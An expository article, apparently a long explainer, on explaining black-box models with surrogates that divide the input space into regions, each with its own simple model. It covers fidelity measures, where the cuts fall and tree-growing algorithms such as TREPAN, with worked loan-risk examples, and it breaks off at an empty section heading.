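# Explaining a black-box model by dividing its inputs into regions with simple models, and what makes such a division optimal

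## What is a surrogate built from regions, and why use one?

A surrogate model is a simple model that people can study in place of a complicated one. Surrogates are needed because many predictors are too large to read, including random forests (averages over many decision trees), boosted trees and neural networks. A bank's analyst can use such a predictor to estimate applicants' risk of default as often as the computing budget allows, but a loan officer would learn nothing from reading its parameters. Such a predictor is a black-box model, denoted $f$.

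To build the surrogate, $g$, the analyst collects a set of inputs, records the output of $f$ at each, and fits a small decision tree or a linear formula to those pairs. This second fit does not use the original labels (who really defaulted). Because the method needs only the outputs of $f$, it works for any kind of black-box model. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), written at the bank Wells Fargo, traces it to the "emulators" of computer experiments and to the "born again trees" of Breiman and Shang in 1997. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) still lists it among the established strategies for explaining complex models. Lenders have a practical reason to care about such explanations, because they have a legal obligation to be able to explain why a customer was denied credit, as *A Survey on the Explainability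 of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) notes.

A surrogate built from regions divides the space of possible inputs into regions and gives each one its own simple model. A person can read the whole surrogate from top to bottom, and it still covers every input.

Fidelity is how closely $g$ reproduces the outputs of $f$, whereas accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true labels. Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, trained a random forest on Boston house prices and then fitted a surrogate with four regions to the forest. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the forest's was 3.40. The mean squared difference from the actual prices was 10.05 for the surrogate and 8.22 for the forest. The first figure is the one that matters for an explanation, because the reader wants to know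 what the forest does. A good surrogate should therefore reproduce the forest's price for a house even when that price is absurd.

### One formula for the whole model

A global surrogate describes $f$ everywhere, and the easiest one to read is a single linear formula with one coefficient per feature. Such a formula is often too crude. Ahuja and colleagues show this with a random forest trained to approximate $(x_1 + x_2)^2$. This target is lowest where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and rises on both sides. A plane can tilt only one way, so the best linear formula misses both slopes, and its mean squared difference from the forest was 5.75. Four regions with a linear model in each reduced this to 0.18.

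A bad global fit can also get the direction of a trend wrong. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that when one model has to fit several different groups in a dataset, it may produce an average that matches none of the groups, or a trend opposite to the one inside every group. They are writing about models of data, but the same can happen to a surrogate, because it is also fitted to data, with the outputs of $f$ as labels.

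A single formula can sometimes compete with a set of local models. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting who earns a high income, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, found that one sparse linear model matched the black box more closely on average, on unseen data, than collections of more specialised local models did. However, it came within their error tolerance for only about 60 per cent of the data points, so the average hid a large minority of cases that the formula explained poorly.

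### One formula for each prediction

The opposite approach explains one prediction at a time rather than the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Suppose a bank wants to explain the score of one applicant, $x$. LIME generates artificial applicants by perturbing the details of $x$, queries $f$ for the score of each, and gives more weight to those closer to $x$. It then fits a linear model with few features to the weighted sample and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

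A surrogate can reveal that an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues used one to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

Such an explanation is a local surrogate, and it holds only near $x$. How near is hard to say. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) fits local models to a neural network around one fixed point and varies the radius of the neighbourhood. The first feature's coefficient is positive at the widest radius but negative at smaller ones. A reader who sees only one of these fits cannot tell that the sign depends on the chosen radius. A linear model is not always enough even close to $x$, so *Beyond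 Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's linear fit with a piecewise-linear one.

Understanding the model as a whole is harder. Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, so one explanation is not enough. Generating many explanations takes a lot of computing. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) reports that LIME generates 5,000 new points for each case, so explaining 10,000 applicants' cases takes 50 million queries. Someone also has to read the explanations, and *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) reports that they vary with the random sample and are hard to combine into a description of a group. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed setting a budget, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at, and using an algorithm to pick a varied set within it. The budget was six in one of their experiments with human subjects.

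A reader who sees six explanations instead of 10,000 may lose little if most of the 10,000 repeat one another. Seppäläinen and colleagues tested this on twelve datasets. They generated 500 local models for a black box, kept a handful, and measured how well those few reproduced the black box's outputs on new data. For the datasets they highlight, as few as five models did about as well as all 500, and sometimes better. So a complicated $f$ may behave like one of a few simple formulas over large parts of its input space.

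Five formulas don't fully explain the model unless the reader also knows which one applies to a given applicant. Seppäläinen and colleagues assign a new case to the formula used for the most similar case in the training data. This works tolerably for prediction, but it isn't a rule that anyone could state. They say their method's main limitation is that it doesn't show which region of the inputs each formula covers, and a partition provides this information.

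### The definition

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use the term regional surrogate for the arrangement between the global and the local one. The formal definition here follows Ahuja and colleagues. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the feature space, the set of all possible inputs. A partition of $\mathcal{X}$ is a list of regions $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ such that

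$$Z_1 \cup \dots \cup Z_K = \mathcal{X} \quad \text{and} \quad Z_i \cap Z_j = \emptyset \ \text{ whenever } i \neq j.$$

Each region $Z_k$ has a local model $M_k$ from some simple family, and the surrogate is

$$g(x) = M_k(x) \quad \text{when } x \in Z_k.$$

The regions cover the input space without overlapping, so every input has exactly one explanation. With $K = 1$ the surrogate is a single global formula, and with as many regions as data points it has one formula per prediction. The analyst wants a small $K$ that keeps the gap between $f$ and $g$, measured by a chosen loss, tolerable.

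Poyiadzi and colleagues give the reason to expect that such a $K$ exists. They treat coverage, the size of the area an explanation is meant to hold for, as a trade-off with fidelity and complexity. A model of the same complexity usually fits better on a smaller area, but an excellent fit to a tiny area is of little use. A partition lets each local model fit a small area while the whole surrogate keeps full coverage. However, the explanation is longer, because the reader has to read $K$ formulas and the boundaries between regions.

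### Reading a surrogate for a loan model

In an invented example, a black-box model predicts the risk, in per cent, that an applicant will default. The surrogate uses two features, income in thousands a year and debt as a percentage of income.

```
Is debt below 40?
├── yes: region Z1    risk = 10 − 0.05 × income + 0.1 × debt
└── no:  Is income below 50?
         ├── yes: region Z2    risk = 20 − 0.2 × income + 0.6 × debt
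         └── no:  region Z3    risk = 12 − 0.05 × income + 0.2 × debt
```

An applicant who earns 30 thousand and has debt of 50 per cent of income takes the "no" branch at the first cut, because the debt is not below 40 per cent. The income is below 50 thousand, so the second cut leads to $Z_2$, where the formula gives a risk of $20 - 6 + 30 = 44$ per cent. The coefficients describe how the black box behaves in this region, where each extra point of debt adds 0.6 points of risk and each extra thousand of income subtracts 0.2.

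For an applicant in $Z_3$, a further point of debt adds only 0.2. Among heavily indebted people, a further point of debt therefore has three times the effect for those with low incomes as for those with higher incomes. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A single linear formula cannot express it because it has only one coefficient for debt. The tree expresses it by cutting on income, which allows the coefficient for debt to differ on each side of the cut.

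A region's coefficients apply only inside that region. If the applicant asks what would happen with an income of 55, the formula for $Z_2$ would give 39 per cent, but the applicant would now be in $Z_3$, where the answer is about 19 per cent. Visani and colleagues designed their method to handle this kind of question. It gives each box-shaped region its own linear model, and the user changes one feature and follows the surrogate from region to region. They also say that, unlike LIME, their method lets the user see exactly how far each local model extends.

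### Kinds of region

The regions of the loan tree are boxes because each cut compares one feature with one threshold. Boxes are the usual choice. A short list of conditions describes each one, and lenders already write rules in that form. A tree like this with a fitted model in each leaf is called a model-based tree. Algorithms for growing one usually choose the cuts one at a time, by recursive splitting.

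A second option is to group the data points into clusters and define each region as all the inputs closest to one cluster's centre. K-LIME, which *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists as a variant of LIME, does this and fits a linear model in each cluster. The clustering ignores $f$, and Hu and colleagues consider this its main defect, because two similar applicants may still lie on either side of a sharp change in the model. They compared clusters with boxes cut by a tree, using eight regions and linear local models for both. On simulated data, the boxes reproduced 83 per cent of the variation in the black-box model's outputs and the best clustering 68 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated inputs contained no natural clusters, which favours their own method, the boxes. But the boxes also did better on real lending data with about 37,000 records, reproducing 75 per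 cent of the variation compared with 59 per cent for the clustering.

The third kind starts from the output. Ahuja and colleagues cut the range of $f$ into intervals and collect the inputs whose outputs fall into each. When each region corresponds to its own interval, the result is an ordered partition. In the valley example, high outputs occur on both slopes, so the inputs that produce them form two separate pieces, and one linear model cannot fit both. Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow each set to be divided further by clustering. The mean squared gap was 0.54 with four intervals and no clustering, compared with the 0.18 mentioned earlier for two intervals with two clusters in each.

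Regions of this kind can show how a feature's importance changes with the predicted price. In the Boston surrogate, which used four price intervals, the local crime rate had an importance score of 0.79 in the region with the lowest predicted prices and 6.61 in the region with the highest. But a house's region depends on the price that $f$ predicts for it, so a reader must run the black-box model to use the surrogate, whereas a tree can assign the house to a region from its features alone.

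### Kinds of local model

The simplest local model is a constant, which gives every input in the region the same predicted value, as in an ordinary regression tree. Visani and colleagues give two reasons against constants. A tree needs many constant regions to follow a slope, which makes it large, and a constant gives no information about which features matter inside its region. Ahuja and colleagues' valley is an example of the first problem. A tree with four constant leaves had a gap of 4.34, hardly better than the single plane.

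A linear local model can't fit a curve within its region, so the tree needs more cuts to approximate one. Hu and colleagues' simulated target contained a squared term, a kink and an interaction, and each accounted for some of the cuts in their tree. A cut therefore doesn't always indicate an interaction.

Additive local models capture curvature within a region by giving each feature its own curve and summing the contributions to get the prediction. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), which introduced the SLIM method, allows linear, spline-based and general additive models in the leaves but excludes interactions from all of them. If the curves fit well, any remaining error must come from interactions, so the method places its cuts to capture them. The drawback is that the reader must study a set of curves in each region instead of a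 linear model's few numbers.

Without any cuts, even the best additive model leaves out the interactions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) shows that a person who receives one curve per feature in place of the model loses exactly the share of the model's variance that is not additive.

The simplest function made entirely of interaction is a product,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2,$$

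with both features spread uniformly over the square from $-1$ to $1$. Where $x_2$ is positive the output rises with $x_1$, and where $x_2$ is negative it falls. Over the whole square the two tendencies cancel, and no single linear model captures any of it.

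## How is the gap between the surrogate and the model measured?

For the product $x_1x_2$, the best linear surrogate over the whole square is the constant 0. Its average squared error is 1/9, its average absolute error is 1/4, and its largest error is 1, at the corners of the square. Regions chosen to make one of these errors small will not always make the others small.

Ahuja and colleagues write the gap as an expected loss,

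$$R(f,g;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(|f(X) - g(X)|)\big].$$

The loss function $\ell$ turns the size of the error at one input into a cost. The weighting distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines how much each input counts. With $\ell(t) = t^2$ the formula gives the mean squared error, and with $\ell(t) = t$ the mean absolute error. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a model known only through its outputs, so the analyst draws $n$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, queries $f$ at each, and takes the average:

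$$\hat{R}(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(|f(x_i) - g(x_i)|).$$

Some papers call this loss "fidelity", including one by Seppäläinen and colleagues, who remark that it is somewhat paradoxical for a lower fidelity to be better. Here, higher fidelity always means a smaller gap.

### Squared, absolute and largest error

Suppose a region contains five applicants, and the black-box model gives four of them a default risk of 10 per cent and the fifth a risk of 60 per cent. If the local model is a constant, the best constant depends on the loss.

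| Constant | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 (the mean) | 400 | 16 | 40 |
| 35 (midway between the extremes) | 625 | 25 | 25 |

Squared error counts a mistake of 40 sixteen times as much as a mistake of 10, so the best constant is the mean, which matches none of the five applicants. Absolute error grows in proportion to the mistake, and its best constant is the median, which is exact for four applicants and wrong by 50 for the fifth. If the gap is measured by the largest error, the best constant is wrong by 25 for everyone. The loss also affects where the regions are cut, because a few extreme outputs can justify their own region under squared error even when they would barely change the average absolute error.

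The gap can be measured by the largest error over a set of inputs instead of the average error. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose using this maximum to check safety. They compare a new model with a reference model that experts already regard as safe, and look for the input where the two differ most. The search covers a "certification set" of every input the model could conceivably receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The same calculation applies to a black-box model and its surrogate.

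*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that a bound on the largest error also bounds the average error under every weighting distribution, while a bound on the average doesn't limit the largest error. The stronger guarantee is hard to obtain for a black box. If both models are decision trees, Wei and colleagues find the largest difference exactly by checking every pair of overlapping leaves. If one is a black box, its output may jump anywhere between two queried points, and in their analysis the search is no easier when the other model is readable. The largest error in a sample of queries is therefore only a lower bound on the true one.

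### Fitting probabilities or fitting classes

When $f$ sorts inputs into classes, the simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs that $f$ and $g$ put in different classes. This rate can be very low even when the surrogate is useless. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network that predicted a pass in the bar exam for over 99 per cent of law students. A surrogate with the single rule "everyone passes" would disagree with that network for less than 1 per cent of them, but it would not explain why the network predicts that any student fails.

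Alongside the overall agreement, Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore report the share of $f$'s positive predictions that $g$ matches, and the same share for $f$'s negative predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists fidelity per class as a measure for unbalanced data.

Most classifiers also produce a probability, and a surrogate fitted to probabilities can differ considerably from one fitted to classes. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5. An applicant at 0.51 is then in the same class as one at 0.99, but not as one at 0.49. Separating 0.51 from 0.99 doesn't improve the fit of a surrogate fitted to the classes, so all its cuts go towards tracing the line between acceptance and refusal. That suits a reader who only wants to know who gets a loan. A surrogate fitted to the probabilities also describes how risk varies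 among accepted applicants and among refused ones, though it may trace the line less closely. It stays usable if the lender later moves the threshold. Wei and colleagues use scores because comparing classes gives only two results, "same" or "different". Visani and colleagues also fit the probability.

The scale of the probabilities matters too. A surrogate that gives a risk of 0.06 where the model gives 0.01 has the same squared error as one that gives 0.55 where the model gives 0.50, even though the first surrogate's risk is six times the model's. For classification, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. By this measure, the first error is more than eight times as large as the second.

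Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, stretch the ends of the probability scale and become infinite at 0 and 1. Random forests often output exactly 0 or 1, so an analyst who uses log-odds has to clip these values at an arbitrary limit. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports a dataset where 60 per cent of the predictions were at the ends of the scale and the choice of limit alone produced an implausible fidelity score of −2.11.

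### Which inputs count

The most obvious weighting distribution is that of the training data. Common kinds of applicant then count for more than rare ones, and a combination of features that never occurs has no weight, so $f$ and $g$ can differ there by any amount without affecting the measured gap. But the number of training points is limited, and a small region may contain only a handful.

A second way is to fit a density to the training data and draw new inputs from it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) does this with a mixture of Gaussian clusters, so its method can draw as many points as needed inside the leaf it is about to split. Within each cluster the features vary independently, so some new inputs combine values that never occur together, though they stay fairly close to real data if the clusters are tight.

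GLEAMS, the method of Visani and colleagues, spreads its query points evenly over the box defined by the features' ranges. They give 0 to 120 as an example range for age. If a second feature is years in employment, from 0 to 80, a third of the points describe people who have worked for longer than they have been alive. The surrogate has to fit the model as closely for these impossible people as for real applicants, which may take extra regions. GLEAMS's global importance scores also weight each region's coefficients by its volume, so a large region with hardly anyone in it can count for more than a small crowded one. Poyiadzi and colleagues use an even grid in a toy example, but don't recommend it in general.

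There is still a case for looking beyond the training data. Wei and colleagues worry about harm from grossly unexpected outputs at inputs that the training data represent poorly, and a weighting distribution copied from that data would give those inputs almost no weight. As a compromise, they search only within some distance of a real data point. Even so, a maximum is very sensitive to where the search stops. They looked for the mortgage applicant whose chance of approval under a new model fell furthest below that under the reference tree. Among real applicants in the test set, this was someone with an income of \$77,000 and a property worth \$415,000. When they widened the search slightly, it was someone with an income of at most \$28,500, a property worth \$120,000 and a loan slightly larger than the property's value. Such a person could exist, but in other data the search might end at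 an impossible input, and the maximum would then describe a failure that would not occur in practice.

### Where to cut a straight line

A simple example of how these choices affect a partition is the model $f(x) = x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with a surrogate made of two constant pieces. The partition depends only on the location of the cut, $c$.

Take squared error first. The best constant in each piece is the mean of $f$ there. At the best cut, the point on the boundary must be equally far from the two constants. If it were closer to the constant on the right, moving the cut a little to the left would reduce the loss. So the cut lies midway between the means of the two pieces, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

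$$c = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}.$$

With uniform weight the means are $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, and the condition gives $c = 0.5$.

Now let the inputs have density $2x$, so that high values are more common than low ones. The means become

$$m_1 = \frac{\int_0^c x \cdot 2x\,dx}{\int_0^c 2x\,dx} = \frac{2c}{3}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{\int_c^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx}{\int_c^1 2x\,dx} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1 + c + c^2}{1 + c}.$$

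Putting these into the condition and multiplying out gives

$$2c(1+c) = 1 + c + c^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c^2 + c - 1 = 0,$$

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is $c = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. The constants are about 0.412 and 0.824. The cut has moved towards the crowded end, where a narrower piece saves more error. Keeping the old cut at 0.5, even with the best constants for the new density, would raise the mean squared error from 0.0155 to 0.0185, or by about a fifth.

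When the gap is measured by the largest error, the best constant for each piece is its midpoint, and the error is half the width of the wider piece. This error is smallest at $c = 0.5$. The density of the inputs doesn't affect this result, as long as inputs can occur all along the interval.

The best cut changes again if the gap is measured by comparing the classes that the surrogate and the model assign. If $x$ is a probability of default and the lender refuses applicants above 0.7, only a cut at 0.7 reproduces every decision. The same black-box model can therefore be explained with a boundary at 0.5, 0.618 or 0.7, depending on how the gap is measured.

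### What an average can hide

A mean squared error of 0.0155 is hard to judge without knowing how much the outputs vary. Analysts therefore often divide by the variance and report R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - g(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines the fidelity of local surrogates as R-squared, the share of the variance in the black-box model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the model's average output scores 0. For the straight line with uniform weight and the cut at 0.5, the mean squared error is 1/48 and the variance is 1/12, so R-squared is 0.75. On new data, the score is negative if the surrogate does worse than the average.

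R-squared is based on squared error, so it can rank surrogates differently from other measures. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compares a language model's surrogates with an analyst's for 32 clinical models. The language model's surrogate was more faithful for 28 of them by R-squared and for 29 by the mean absolute difference in log-odds, so the two measures rank the surrogates differently for at least one model.

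A surrogate with a high R-squared can still be badly wrong for some cases. Suppose the outputs of $f$ have variance 1, the surrogate is exact for 99 per cent of cases, and its squared error is 1 for the remaining 1 per cent. The mean squared error is 0.01 and R-squared is 0.99. If there are 10,000 applicants, the surrogate is wrong by one standard deviation for 100 of them. R-squared is the same whether those 100 are scattered at random or are all self-employed people under 25.

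The variance a surrogate misses can also be the part that made the black-box model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that reproduced a neural network's outputs with high R-squared but lost its advantage over simpler models. Some predicted the true labels worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's agreement with the model varies between groups of people. They fitted global surrogates, either small trees or additive models, to black-box models for four datasets, and compared the average agreement on held-out cases with the agreement for the group where it was lowest. On a dataset about prisoners and reoffending, the difference was below one percentage point. On the law students' data, which has five racial groups, it reached 13.5 points for an additive surrogate of a neural network and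 11.5 for a tree. The group with the lowest agreement was not always the smallest, and training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group did not reliably eliminate the difference. Yao and colleagues advise analysts to report the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

A partition makes this easy, because the expected loss is a weighted sum over the regions:

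$$R(f,g;\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(X \in Z_k)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(|f(X) - g(X)|) \,\big|\, X \in Z_k\big].$$

The analyst can print each region's loss and the share of cases it covers next to the region's formula. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity separately for each rule, since a rule describes only a subset of the inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) labels each leaf of a surrogate tree with the estimated probability that the black-box model agrees with the leaf's prediction.

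R-squared is less useful inside a region than over the whole space. A constant local model always has an R-squared of 0, however small its errors, because it accounts for none of the variation within its region. Linear models have a milder form of this problem. Visani and colleagues keep splitting until R-squared in a leaf exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. Where $f$ is almost flat, nonlinear variation too small to matter could keep R-squared below that threshold. Measuring error in the original units, such as "wrong by 2 percentage points of risk on average", avoids this problem.

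All of these figures should come from inputs not used to choose the cuts, because the cuts are fitted to the sample used to choose them. Balagopalan and colleagues reserved a tenth of each dataset for this purpose. New test cases are easier to get for a surrogate than for an ordinary predictor, because $f$ supplies the outputs and there is no need to wait for real outcomes, such as loan defaults. Even small regions need many test cases. If a leaf holds 20 and the surrogate agrees with $f$ on all of them, the true disagreement rate could easily be 10 per cent, because a leaf with that rate would show no disagreements in 20 cases about one time in eight. Test cases from the same weighting distribution also can't reveal errors at inputs to which that distribution gives no weight.

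### How much a sum of curves can reproduce

Some explanations aren't surrogates. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average prediction changes when the analyst sets one feature to each possible value and leaves the other features as they are in the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, from September 2026, turns such explanations into predictors so that it can compare them using R-squared. To predict for a new input, the method adds up the heights of the features' curves at that input's values and adjusts the overall level. It then measures how well the resulting predictions match the black-box model's on unseen data. The method fits nothing else, so a good score reflects the explanation rather than a learner added afterwards.

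The paper's main theorem concerns additive functions, which have the form $a_0 + a_1(x_1) + \dots + a_p(x_p)$. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves has the lowest mean squared error of any additive function. Independence is needed because the curve for $x_j$ averages the model's output over all values of the other features. When the features are independent, this equals the average output among inputs that have that value of $x_j$. Subtracting the curves from the model then leaves a remainder that averages zero at every value of each feature, so no further one-feature curve can reduce the error. The R-squared of this sum, $R^2_{\text{add}}$, is the additive share of the model's variance, and the rest is interaction.

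The product $x_1x_2$ illustrates both the theorem and its limits. When the features are independent on the square, both partial dependence curves are flat, $R^2_{\text{add}}$ is 0, and no additive surrogate could do better. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the product equals $x_1^2$ on every input that occurs, so a single curve can reproduce it exactly. But the partial dependence curves are still flat, because they average over pairs of values that never occur together. Their sum therefore has an $R^2$ of 0, although the best additive surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1.

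The experiments cover 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of black-box model. On the real data, the average R-squared was 0.70 for partial dependence curves, 0.80 for curves built from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, and 0.54 for curves built from LIME. Shuffling the values along each partial dependence curve lowered its score to −0.65, so the score depends on the content of the explanation.

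As the theorem predicts, SHAP's advantage over partial dependence relies on dependence between features. SHAP was slightly worse on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

Correlation between features lowered the scores far more for some black-box models than for others. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, the summed partial dependence curves scored 0.91 for a random forest but only 0.54 for a neural network. Rescaling each curve by a fitted coefficient raised the network's score to about 0.81. The paper suggests that a forest's outputs stay within the range of its leaf values even at unrealistic inputs, while a network extrapolates, but it does not test this. The paper also leaves out one real dataset where partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages, so the figure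 of 0.70 probably overstates the method's performance.

If the features are independent, dividing the input space can add at most $1 - R^2_{\text{add}}$ to the R-squared of a surrogate with additive local models. Features in real data are seldom independent, and in 48 per cent of the paper's comparisons on such data, explanations other than partial dependence scored above this supposed limit. To measure what the division contributes, an analyst should therefore fit a single additive surrogate directly to the outputs of $f$ and compare the partition with it.

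## How does recursive splitting choose the cuts?

A single additive surrogate reproduces none of the product $x_1x_2$ on the square, so any fidelity has to come from the cuts. Most algorithms that look for cuts grow a tree. They begin with one node, the root, which contains the whole input space, and repeat the same loop:

1. Fit a local model to the outputs of $f$ in the node.
2. Score the candidate cuts, each of which compares one feature with one threshold.
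3. Cut the node in two at the best candidate.
4. Do the same in both halves until a stopping rule applies.

Some algorithms then prune the tree by removing cuts that contributed little. The loop is greedy, meaning it takes the cut with the best immediate gain and never revises it. It can therefore miss a cut that would help only after further cuts.

### The first cut of a product

Suppose the local models are linear and the first cut divides the square at $x_1 = c$. In a piece where $x_1$ covers an interval of width $w$ with midpoint $m$, write $x_1 = m + u$. The model is then

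$$x_1x_2 = m\,x_2 + u\,x_2.$$

A linear formula reproduces $m\,x_2$ exactly but none of $u\,x_2$, which averages zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$. The squared error in the piece is therefore $\frac{w^2}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{w^2}{36}$. The two pieces have widths $1+c$ and $1-c$ and contain inputs in the same proportion, so the total is

$$L(c) = \frac{(1+c)^3 + (1-c)^3}{72} = \frac{1+3c^2}{36}.$$

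The best cut is at $c = 0$. It lowers the mean squared error from 1/9 to 1/36 and raises R-squared from 0 to 0.75. The surrogate is now $-x_2/2$ on the left and $x_2/2$ on the right. By symmetry, cutting $x_2$ at 0 would do equally well.

With constant local models, by contrast, no first cut improves the fit, because the product averages zero on both sides of any cut. A greedy algorithm then has no basis for choosing one cut over another. The choice of local model therefore affects which cuts an algorithm can find, as well as what the reader sees in each leaf.

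### Constant leaves and extra queries

As an ordinary decision tree grows, it has less data for choosing each new cut. With 1,000 training points and even cuts, a node five levels down contains about 31, and the algorithm must choose the next cut using only those. A surrogate doesn't have this problem, because the analyst can query $f$ for more data.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) used this advantage in TREPAN, an algorithm that explains a neural network by a tree with one class per leaf. In the paper's experiments, TREPAN assembled at least 1,000 inputs that satisfied all the conditions on the path to a node before choosing that node's cut. It used the training points that reached the node, generated the rest, and took the classes from the network. TREPAN draws each feature of a generated input separately from an estimate of that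 feature's distribution, so the generated inputs do not reflect correlations between features.

TREPAN also chooses which node to cut next. It gives each node the priority

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those that the tree classifies as the network does. A node with 40 per cent of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.9 has priority 0.04. One with only 10 per cent of the inputs but a fidelity of 0.5 has priority 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. If the analyst stops the algorithm early, the cuts made so far are the ones that promised the most.

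A cut in TREPAN can combine several conditions. For example, an applicant might go left if at least two of three statements are true: debt is above 40 per cent of income, income is below 50 thousand, and the current job is less than a year old. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time as long as this separates the classes better. A node becomes a leaf when the queries show, with high confidence, that at least 95 per cent of its inputs belong to one class. The analyst can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 cuts.

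TREPAN's trees agreed with the network on 95.9 per cent of held-out cases for congressional voting records, 94.1 per cent for heart disease, 92.4 per cent for protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7 per cent for promoters, another DNA task. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN needed 10 cuts, while C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained on the true labels, needed 155. Counting cuts somewhat overstates TREPAN's advantage, because its cuts can combine several conditions, but its tree still had only 36 conditions against 155 for C4.5. The promoter tree is a poor explanation of the network, because it matched the true labels more often (87.6 per cent of cases) than it matched the network.

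*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* keeps the idea of querying inside each node but draws the inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Each cut compares one feature with a threshold. For classification, the algorithm scores a cut by the fall in Gini impurity. If $p_y$ is the share of inputs in a node that $f$ puts in class $y$, the impurity is

$$P(\text{node}) \times \Big(1 - \sum_y p_y^2\Big),$$

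and the gain is the node's impurity minus that of its two halves. Suppose $f$ accepts half of the applicants at the root. The impurity is 0.5. If a cut produces two equal groups, one with 80 per cent accepted and the other with 20 per cent, each has an impurity of $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$, and the gain is 0.18.

The method of drawing inputs matters for deep nodes. Breiman and Shang's older "born-again trees" approach draws inputs from the whole space and discards those that don't reach the node. If a node contains one input in a thousand, it takes about 1,000 draws to get a useful one. Because the features are independent within each Gaussian cluster, the newer algorithm can cut off each feature's distribution at the edges of the node and draw directly from what remains.

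The paper proves a convergence theorem. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the greedy loop would grow with unlimited queries, and $\hat{T}$ the tree it grows with $n$ queries per node. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is an $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\hat{T}(x) = T^*(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the fitted distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that $\mathcal{P}$ has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded domain and that no two cuts tie for best. The theorem concerns only the randomness of the queries. It doesn't say that $T^*$ is close to $f$, or that $T^*$ is the best tree of its size. In the product example there is always a tie, because every first cut gains zero.

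In the experiments, the extra queries helped by varying amounts. The new algorithm had higher fidelity than CART, the classic greedy algorithm for trees with constant leaves, on all 12 combinations of a dataset and a black-box model. For a random forest that predicted students' grades, the new algorithm's mean squared gap was 0.40, compared with 0.64 for CART. For a forest trained on breast cancer data, the new algorithm's F1 score (a measure of agreement that combines missed cases with false alarms) was only slightly higher, at 0.957 compared with 0.945.

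The trees also became more repeatable. The paper extracted ten trees from one random forest for diabetes risk and counted how often corresponding nodes had exactly the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 queries per node, 52 per cent of nodes matched, against 22 per cent for born-again trees. With 20,000 queries, the figures were 67 and 25 per cent, so a third of the nodes in the paper's trees still differed between runs.

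### Linear and additive leaves

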